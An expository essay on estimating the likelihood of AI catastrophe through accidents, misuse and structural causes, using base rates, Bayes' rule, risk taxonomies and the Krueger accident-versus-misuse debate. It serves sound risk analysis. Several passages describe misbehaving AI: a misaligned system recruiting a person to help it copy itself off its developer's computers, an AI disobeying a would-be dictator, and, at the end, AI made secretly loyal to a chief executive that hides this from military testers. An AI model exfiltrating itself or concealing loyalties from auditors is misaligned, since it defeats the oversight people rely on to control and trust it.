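# How likely are the different paths to an AI catastrophe? Base rates, accidents and misuse

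## What a prior probability of an AI catastrophe is

An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm that results from building or using artificial intelligence. It could happen through several failure paths, which are the kinds of causal route from AI to the disaster. In an accident, nobody who built or ran the system intended the harm. In misuse, a person or group used AI to cause harm intentionally. A structural cause is a pressure, such as competition between companies or states, that makes harm more likely without any one actor intending it or making a clear error. Governments, companies and researchers have limited money and attention to divide among these paths, and how they should divide them depends partly on how probable each path is.

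A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. If a forecaster reads a report of an AI system deceiving its testers, their prior is the probability of catastrophe they gave before reading it. Their probability afterwards, which may be different, becomes their prior for the next report. Two people may quote different priors because they disagree about the world, or only because one treats as background knowledge what the other treats as new evidence.

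### Base rates and reference classes

Many priors come from past frequencies. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a stated kind, and those cases are the reference class. If 3 of 200 chemical plants had a serious explosion over ten years, the 200 plants are the reference class and the base rate is 1.5% per decade.

Base rates and priors are easy to confuse. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, defined a base rate by the kind of data it is based on and a prior by when it comes in the order of information. A prior can rest on a base rate, a theory or a hunch.

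Every case belongs to many reference classes, and different classes give different answers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote about this "problem of the reference class" in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses the stock example of a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose chance of reaching 61 depends on which mortality table one consults. The paper treats this as a difficulty for theories that give each event a single true probability, and argues that it is not actually a problem. But a forecaster who needs a number must still pick a class, and the choice involves a trade-off. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel. The publisher could look at all hardcover novels, which are numerous but very mixed, or at the same author's earlier books, which closely resemble the new one but may not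 cover the range of possible outcomes.

The choice of reference class can change an estimate a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the chances of various global disasters. For nuclear catastrophe, forecasters most often gave a base rate of zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Others used hostile uses of nuclear weapons as the class and counted one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they grouped the two bombings together. Some excluded the Second World War as an outlier, which returned the count to zero. One team noted that such choices changed the final probability by a factor of ten or more.

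### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from the record of similar past cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case in front of them. *The outside view*, by Collins, retells an episode from Kahneman's career. Kahneman was on a team writing a textbook, and everyone on it, including an expert on such projects, had just estimated how long the work would take. When Kahneman asked how comparable teams had fared, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert also ranked the team slightly below average. None of this knowledge had informed the expert's own estimate. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

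The inside view tends to mislead planners because a plan can fail in many ways. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The inside view can make forecasts of catastrophe too low or too high. Forecasters may underestimate the total risk if they examine many unlikely routes to disaster one at a time, and they may overestimate the risk from a single long route if a vivid account makes them forget that every step has to happen.

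Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, measured how little weight people give to base rates. They told one group of volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group that the numbers were 70 and 30. Both groups read the same five descriptions and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The gap should have been much wider, because a description that merits 50% in the first group merits about 84% in the second. When the volunteers had no description, they answered 30% and 70%, so they understood the base rate but gave it little weight once they had personal details.

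Kahneman and Tversky explained that people judge by resemblance, which they called representativeness. A man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles resembles the common picture of an engineer, and he resembles it just as much when few people in the room are engineers. In the 1977 report they added that people neglect base rates more when a problem seems unique, when they know the particular case in detail and when they are deeply involved in it. All three conditions apply to people who study AI risk closely, so they have reason to check a forecast they built from detail alone, although the detail may still be right.

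The two views can also be combined. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. Suppose that books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, that an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and that the correlation between the editor's predictions and actual sales is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the editor's predictions had no relation to sales, the forecast would be 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet evaluated this method systematically.

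### Bayes' rule in odds form

Evidence about the case at hand should move a prior, and Bayes' rule determines how far. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Odds of 1:9 mean one chance in favour for every nine against, which is a probability of 1/10. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

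Suppose investigators have records of 100 past plant failures, of which 90 were accidents and 10 were sabotage. Another plant fails. Before anyone inspects it, the odds of sabotage are 10:90, or 1:9. The investigators then find that an access log is missing, which is three times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. The odds become 3:9, or 1:3, so the probability of sabotage is now 25%.

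This figure is low, even though a missing log is evidence of sabotage, because accidents are nine times as common. If the log goes missing in 9 of the 10 sabotage cases (90%) and 27 of the 90 accidents (30%), it is three times as likely to go missing in a sabotage case. But only 9 of the 36 cases with a missing log are sabotage. For the odds to be even, a missing log would have to be nine times as likely in a sabotage case as in an accident.

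Evidence that is equally likely whether a hypothesis is true or false has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change the probability of the hypothesis. Kahneman and Tversky tested this case too, using a description of a well-liked, highly motivated man called Dick that gave no hint of his profession. The correct answers were the base rates of 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%, so an uninformative description had led people to disregard the base rates.

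### The probability of a path and its share

The 25% in the plant example is the probability of a particular cause, given that a plant has failed. It doesn't measure how often plants fail. The same distinction applies to AI. The absolute probability of a path is the chance that a catastrophe will happen that way within some period. Its conditional share is the probability that the path was the cause, given that an AI catastrophe has happened. The share is the path's absolute probability divided by the probability of any AI catastrophe.

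The two can move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity every catastrophe in them has one main cause, either accident or misuse. At the start, the position is this:

| Path | Absolute probability | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 8% | 80% |
| Misuse | 2% | 20% |
| Any AI catastrophe | 10% | 100% |

Engineers then learn to build much safer systems, and new controls make misuse half as likely:

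| Path | Absolute probability | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | 50% |
| Misuse | 1% | 50% |
| Any AI catastrophe | 2% | 100% |

The probability of a catastrophe from misuse has halved, from 2% to 1%, but its share of the total probability has risen from 20% to 50%. Someone who saw only the shares would conclude that misuse had become more dangerous.

Published questions ask either for the probability of an AI catastrophe or for AI's share among all global catastrophes. The *Ragnarök Question Series* on the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The forecast stood at 25%, with 468 people taking part. Because this is AI's share, it is compatible with a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe if the chance of any global catastrophe is 4%, and with a 10% chance if the chance of any is 40%.

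Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first for the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, and then for the most likely primary cause if that outcome occurred. The median probability was 10%, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI. The 88% is a share of answers and doesn't measure how likely loss of control would be as the cause of such an outcome, because a model would name it even if it rated it only slightly above the other causes. Kauk also cautions that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo what people have written.

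### How large a catastrophe

A probability of catastrophe means little without a threshold, the amount of harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe. The thresholds in use differ enormously. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at an AI model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a committee of the California Assembly, set the number at 100 people. One could equally choose a million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 alive.

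Some outcomes cannot be measured in deaths. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but lose all lasting influence over the future. They argue that each outcome needs its own case. Showing that AI could cause a global disaster, for example, does not show that no scattered population would survive and rebuild. Public estimates often do not distinguish between these outcomes. People in the field use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

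Which of two risks ranks higher can depend on the threshold for harm. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, gave nuclear weapons a median 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI about half that. But they gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction, 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear figure dropped so steeply partly because some people live in places unlikely to be targeted, such as the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Metaculus forecasts from September 2023, collected in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, rated AI about twice as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity and more than fifty times as likely to cause near extinction.

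The choice of threshold can also change how the paths to an AI catastrophe rank against each other. A path that produces many small disasters and hardly ever a large one could rank first at 50 deaths and last at extinction. The threshold also determines how much history there is to learn from. Industrial disasters that killed more than 50 people are common enough to study. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably no recorded event has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades to do so.

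### Why there is no direct base rate

No AI catastrophe has happened at the higher thresholds, so there are no past cases to count. Lower thresholds don't help much. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology, when the worry is about future systems. Forecasters therefore use substitutes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) sorts these into induction from analogous events, deduction from a model of how the world works, and subjective judgement. The analogies include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI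 and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that every reference class is imperfect and that AI differs from other cases only in degree, but they think the difference is too large for the resulting number to justify policy. Others find the exercise worthwhile if it yields a range. For example, *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives priors for human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes and how they are combined.

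## Accident, misuse and the cases that fit neither

A forecaster who wants to divide the probability of an AI catastrophe between accident and misuse needs a rule for sorting cases. Both words depend on intention, and several parties may have intentions about the same system. A company develops it, an operator such as a bank or an army runs it, and users give it instructions. An advanced AI system may also pursue aims of its own. The rule must specify whose intentions count, and whether that party must have intended a harmful use, some lesser harm or the catastrophe itself.

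### Whose intention counts

Misuse requires a person who intended the harm, whether a developer, an operator, a user or a thief. Without such a person the harm is an accident, even if carelessness caused it. Because only human intentions count, the deaths would be an accident even if an AI system set out to kill people against the wishes of everyone who built and ran it.

Misdesign is an accident caused by the system itself, because its developers built or trained it to do something they didn't intend. Misalignment is the form of misdesign in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not want. Some accidents involve no misdesign, such as when an operator enters the wrong target into a system that works as intended.

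Other writers define accident and misuse differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that may result from poor design, which is close to misdesign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for failures that happen even though developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices, which excludes negligence. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) counts misuse that ordinary users commit by mistake as well as deliberate misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a classification of real incidents, defines misuse as harmful use that departs from the provider's intended purpose, so a developer who builds a system in order to hurt people does not misuse it.

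Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe. They sort risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent:

- In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- In a mistake, the system causes harm unknowingly. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.
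- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already makes disasters from human mistakes very rare. Their comparison doesn't settle whether accidents or misuse are more likely to cause severe harm, because accidents in the broad sense include misalignment as well as mistakes.

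### Structural causes

A technology can also do harm when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of the European railways before the First World War. Because railway schedules interlocked, states had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty.

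Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that talk of accident and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, and that the causes often lie further back. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's missiles and submarines, the other might fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in cyber operations, where stronger offensive tools would give states more reason to break into each other's networks early.

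The circumstances people work in can also affect how they build and use AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

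Governments can relieve such pressure on companies through regulation and liability law, but no higher authority can do the same for states. A state's leaders can know that a weapon is prone to accidents and still feel unable to do without it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

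Calling a catastrophe an accident or misuse suggests that changing one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the risk, whether by making an engineer more careful or by denying a malicious user access. When the cause is structural, such a change makes little difference to the risk. If five companies are racing and one drops out to do more testing, the other four may still release unsafe systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the avalanche.

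Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat race pressure as one of four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Malicious use is intentional. An example is a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen.
- The AI race is structural. Competition pushes companies to put profit before safety and armies to automate warfare.
- Organisational risks are accidental, like the disasters at Chernobyl and on the Challenger space shuttle, and a weak safety culture makes them worse.
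- Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this source internal.

Under the broad definition, organisational accidents and harm from rogue AIs that nobody meant to release are both accidents. A forecaster who gave each of the four sources a quarter of the risk would therefore classify roughly half of it as accidental, and would still have to decide how to classify the risk from the AI race.

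*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, presents structure as a way of looking at any risk instead of a separate class of risks. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but was also at least partly an accident. If researchers under pressure to publish release a model that others use to spread false information, the harm has a structural cause but is still misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives changed.

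Both usages are coherent, but they produce different numbers. If a forecaster treats structural risk as an exclusive category, its share reduces what is left for accident and misuse. If the forecaster treats structure as a perspective, structural causes can contribute to 60% of the risk while accidents make up 80%, because the same case can count towards both figures. Published risk categories are not always exclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and notes that a risk may belong to more than one.

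### Krueger's objection and the replies

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued that the two terms together give a false picture of existential risk (x-risk). Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because some of the risk falls on others, and compares the problem to climate change. Krueger wrote that "accident" makes the resulting disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants that, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

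Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Talk of accidents may lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though competition gives developers reasons to be less careful.

Several people replied that calling something an accident means the people involved didn't want it to happen, and leaves open whether they were to blame. Steven Byrnes proposed a test using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. If an AGI kills everyone, did the people who turned it on want that to happen? Byrnes finds that newcomers keep assuming they did, even after repeated explanations, and argues that the field therefore needs words to distinguish intended catastrophes from unintended ones. Byrnes added that people commonly use the word "accident" even when someone was obviously negligent. A driver who closes their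 eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, and the US commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame.

Rob Bensinger also defended the distinction, basing it on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. Another commenter had suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", but Bensinger thought that developers who did not feel reckless would assume the word didn't apply to them. Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind plan, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents even though they blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if no particular person or organisation was at fault.

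Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point but maintained that "structural" often describes reality better. Krueger also clarified that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed, and would call it neither an accident nor misuse if two countries each told an AGI to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire.

Part of this dispute is about how much the word "accident" covers. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a scale from law:

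| Level | What the person knew or wanted |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

Krueger thinks people usually hear "accident" in the narrow sense at the bottom of this scale. Byrnes uses the word for harm at any level of the scale that the people responsible did not want. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore report very different shares for accident. The broad sense is easier to apply because nobody has to establish what the developers knew, but it groups blameless failures with reckless ones, which race pressure affects much more directly.

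### Four hard cases

**A would-be dictator whose AI disobeys.** Suppose someone orders an AI system to seize control of a country, and it takes power from everyone, including that person. Bensinger counts this as an accident, because the would-be dictator's goals don't matter if no one can make the system serve them. It could also be called misuse, because the person meant to do grave harm and keeping the system away from such people would have prevented the disaster.

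The answer may also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe. Suppose the system obeyed at first and killed a thousand people in a coup, then stopped obeying and killed millions. If the threshold is 50 deaths, the coup was already a catastrophe, and it was misuse. If the threshold is a million, the catastrophe came only after the system stopped obeying, so it was an accident.

Suppose a company knowingly skips three months of safety tests because a rival is about to release a product, and the company's system then causes a catastrophe. The company did not want this, so it is an accident in the broad sense. On the legal scale, it is recklessness. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms by whether one group is mainly accountable for the technology, what that group expected and whether it meant to do harm. This case would be "willful indifference" if the company foresaw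 a substantial risk to society, and "worse than expected" if it did not.

Safety engineers distinguish the skipped tests from the disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that they call a condition that can lead to harm a hazard, even if no harm has followed yet. Competition may have produced the hazard, but whether the disaster belongs in an exclusive structural category depends on what would have happened if the company had waited. If the rival would probably have caused a similar disaster, the company's decision made little difference.

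Suppose criminals steal a model to extort money from hospitals, and a fault causes it to disable power grids across a continent. The criminals intended harm, but far less than they caused. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* would classify this as misuse by a third party. Byrnes's test would classify it as an accident, because the people who ran the model did not want the blackout. Hendrycks and colleagues list theft by malicious actors under organisational risks and recommend better information security.

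A catastrophe may have more than one cause. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats a malfunction as necessary for losing control of an AI system, and notes that misuse can cause the malfunction. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which a misaligned system gets a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. They recommend using safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in such cases.

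Suppose two states let AI systems respond to each other's military moves at machine speed. Both systems do exactly what their builders specified, and a small clash becomes a major war. Nobody intended harm on that scale, so the war is an accident in the broad sense, but making the systems more reliable would not have prevented it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective would focus on the rivalry and the demand for speed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly classes conflict arising from an AI race as unintentional. But Critch and Russell's "state weaponization" category covers AI that states build to do harm, and the systems could belong there if the governments meant them to kill enemy soldiers.

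These disagreements can reverse the ranking of the paths. The shares in the table below are invented, and each hard case makes up 10% of the total probability of an AI catastrophe. The outcome rule counts a case as misuse only if someone wanted the catastrophe. The purpose rule counts it as misuse if someone used AI to harm or threaten others, even on a smaller scale. The structural rule follows the outcome rule but puts cases in a separate category if changing one actor's behaviour would not have prevented them. For this rule, the table assumes that the rival company would have caused a similar disaster.

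| Case | Share | Outcome rule | Purpose rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear accidents | 30% | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Clear misuse | 30% | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| Dictator's AI disobeys | 10% | Accident | Misuse | Accident |
| Developer skips tests | 10% | Accident | Accident | Structural |
| Stolen model malfunctions | 10% | Accident | Misuse | Accident |
| Military system escalates | 10% | Accident | Misuse | Structural |
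| Total accident | | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Total misuse | | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Total structural | | – | – | 20% |

Both rules classify the same expected events, but accident's share is more than twice that of misuse under the outcome rule and smaller than that of misuse under the purpose rule. If Krueger is right about race pressure, many of the clear accidents might be structural too. Reclassifying two thirds of the clear accidents as structural would raise the structural share to 40%, making it the largest.

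The way doubtful cases are classified can change whether accident or misuse ranks as the larger risk if those cases add up to more than the gap between the clear ones. If clear accidents made up 60% of the risk, clear misuse 10% and doubtful cases 30%, accident would stay ahead even if every doubtful case counted as misuse. The argument that malice is rare is strongest under the outcome rule, because far fewer people want a global catastrophe than want money, power or a military advantage.

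### The MIT AI Risk Repository

One way to avoid inventing the shares would be to count the risks that experts have already described. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The March 2026 version of the paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks. The researchers use a causal taxonomy to sort the risks by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent (whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether the risk arises before or after deployment, when people start using the system). Each part of the taxonomy also has an "other" level for mixed or unclear risks.

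The researchers had enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks:

| Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 38% | Intentional: 35% | Before deployment: 13% |
| AI: 42% | Unintentional: 35% | After deployment: 62% |
| Other: 20% | Other: 30% | Other: 25% |

The 35% of risks classified as intentional cover deliberate action by AI systems as well as misuse by people. A system that deliberately disempowers people could count as intentional even if no human wanted it to. According to the paper's breakdown, intentional human action accounts for about 23% of the classified risks and intentional AI action for at least 8%. Unintentional AI action accounts for about 20% and unintentional human action for about 9%. The causal taxonomy has no level for structural causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists race pressure as "competitive dynamics"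 in a second taxonomy, which sorts risks by subject.

Each entry in the database is a risk that someone described, and it may never have occurred, so these percentages don't measure how often anything happens. The count also depends on how finely authors divide their subject. A document that lists fraud, blackmail and impersonation separately contributes three entries, while one that covers every kind of loss of control under a single heading contributes one. The same danger can also appear several times if several documents describe it.

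The number of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository grows as researchers add documents, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI has become. *Repository Update* (2025) reports about 770 risks from 43 documents in August 2024 and over 1,700 in December 2025, after the team had added 31 more documents.

Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as the source document presented it, usually with one person doing the coding, and they have not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks in the same way. They also say that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity, so a biased hiring tool and human extinction can each count as one entry. The equal shares for intentional and unintentional risks show how often the 74 documents described each kind, and they are not base rates.

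## The argument that honest mistakes are likelier than malice

If misuse means that someone wanted the catastrophe itself, there is a simple argument for expecting most of the risk to come from accidents. It has four premises:

1. Few people want a catastrophe.
2. Most of the people who build the strongest AI systems don't want one.
3. A misdesigned system can do harm without anyone having a bad motive.
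4. Someone who wants to do harm with a very capable AI system must first get it to obey. If they fail, any disaster that follows is an accident.

The conclusion is that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, is more likely to be an accident than misuse. Accidents here include those caused by recklessness. The conclusion doesn't cover how likely a catastrophe is.

The premises don't show how much rarer misuse is than honest mistakes. That depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe, how many of them would try, and how often well-meant systems go wrong.

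### Hanlon's razor

The argument resembles Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should never attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. It is named after Robert Hanlon, who contributed it to a 1980 collection of jokes about Murphy's law. The maxim is good advice in daily life because people make mistakes far more often than they set out to do harm. A host who leaves someone's name off an invitation, for example, probably forgot it.

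Malice may explain a larger share of catastrophes than of small harms, because most mistakes do little damage, while someone acting maliciously may be trying to cause a disaster. Suppose that mistakes are 100 times as common as malicious acts, but that a malicious act is 200 times as likely to end in catastrophe. Before anyone knows how bad the outcome was, the odds of malice are 1:100. Learning that it was a catastrophe multiplies those odds by 200, which gives 2:1, or a probability of about 67%. With these invented figures, presuming a mistake, as Hanlon's razor advises, would be right for almost every small harm but usually wrong for catastrophes.

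### Bostrom's 2002 ranking

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways in which a sudden disaster could make intelligent life from Earth extinct, ordered roughly from most to least probable. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, with a malicious person releasing tiny self-replicating robots to destroy the biosphere. A badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, after nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Accidental release of self-replicating robots comes sixth.

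The paper therefore ranked a form of malice above misdesign, but the two entries concern different technologies. In nanotechnology, Bostrom thought malice was a greater concern than accidents because responsible engineers could make them very unlikely. For example, engineers could build robots that need a rare chemical, or keep the robots in sealed environments. These precautions would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm, and Bostrom expected a destructive robot to be easier to build than a defence against it.

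For AI the order is reversed. The extinction list has no entry for people using a superintelligence to kill everyone. A separate list covers futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what is possible and desirable. On that list, Bostrom ranked a flawed superintelligence just above a repressive world government, which a small group could set up if it controlled the first superintelligence.

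Bostrom's reasoning about nanotechnology suggests that the argument from honest mistakes is weaker when careful engineers can reliably prevent accidents, because most of the remaining risk then comes from people who want to do harm. Bostrom added that circumstances may not allow such care. States might build weapons with nanotechnology, as they did with nuclear technology, and keep them in a condition that makes accidental war a constant danger.

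### Who wants everyone dead?

The first premise is most plausible when the catastrophe is human extinction. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of people want to exterminate humanity. They infer this, without a count, from the size and variety of the world's population, which includes people with severe mental illness, traumatic histories and very unusual beliefs.

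Kallenborn and Ackerman take some comfort from the difficulty of the task. It would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group's members usually need a shared motive, which few ideologies supply. They consider religious or utopian movements that want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one, and radical environmentalists who want to save nature from people. They also consider a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that ethics should aim to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend killing everyone, since the dead do not suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has adopted it as a programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) adds lone attackers, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they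 die.

Even groups with apocalyptic beliefs often want something short of extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. The environmental group RISE wanted a small band of revolutionaries to survive and repopulate the planet. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence and causing extinction. A lower threshold for catastrophe would include more of these aims, so more people would count as dangerous.

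Surveys produce much larger numbers, but they measure other things. According to *What is malevolence?*, a forum essay on personality traits such as sadism and psychopathy, over 16% of more than 37,000 people in one study agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a rough estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics, using support for ideological violence as a stand-in for fanaticism. Some respondents may endorse violence that they would never commit, and others may hide their views.

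A handful of people among 8 billion is about one in a billion. The estimate for fanatics is up to a hundred million times higher, but almost none of them want to kill everyone. No survey or police record shows how many people would seriously try. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that nobody would be left to study a successful attempt, and that failed attempts may differ from one that would succeed. The wish to kill everyone is probably very rare, but the evidence can't show whether one person in a million has it or one in a billion.

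### Power and war

Far more people want power than want everyone dead. Some definitions of existential catastrophe include permanent totalitarian rule, and Kallenborn and Ackerman note that this greatly increases the number of possible perpetrators. Many leaders in history have wanted to dominate others on a huge scale, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think Hitler or Stalin would have sought control of the whole world if they had had the means.

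Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why advanced AI may make it easier for a small group to take over a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed one leader, the leader would no longer need people's cooperation. The leader would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Forethought adds that the new rulers might use AI to stay in power indefinitely and, if they controlled the country with the most advanced AI, might extend their rule to the rest of the world.

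A defender of the first premise can reply that a ruler needs people to rule. People who want power very rarely want extinction, so the premise still holds if only extinction counts as a catastrophe. It is much weaker if permanent disempowerment also counts, because someone who seizes lasting control of the world has then caused a catastrophe on purpose, even if few people die.

War raises a similar problem, because governments at war intend to kill large numbers of people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and attributes most of the deaths to totalitarian and authoritarian regimes. If a catastrophe means at least a million deaths, some political leaders have wanted one and had an army to carry it out.

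Still, not every war that involves AI would be misuse. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates war as the biggest misuse threat, because new technologies have often proved destructive through war and because there are several clear ways AI could lead to a larger war. But Martin counts any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions as misuse, including wars that escalate because automated systems miscalculate. Those wars are accidents if nobody wanted the escalation. The ratings also rest on initial intuition, as Martin acknowledges.

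### The people who build the systems

Even if most people at AI companies have good intentions, the second premise concerns a much smaller group. Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They would have the earliest access to the strongest systems and the authority to change them.

One of Forethought's scenarios begins with a company that has replaced most of its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. The executive, seeking personal control, tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, while appearing to serve its users and obey the law. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the army buys robots that run on these systems, tests them and finds nothing wrong, because the company's AI is better at hiding loyalties than the army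 is at detecting them. The executive can then order a coup without having recruited anyone else.

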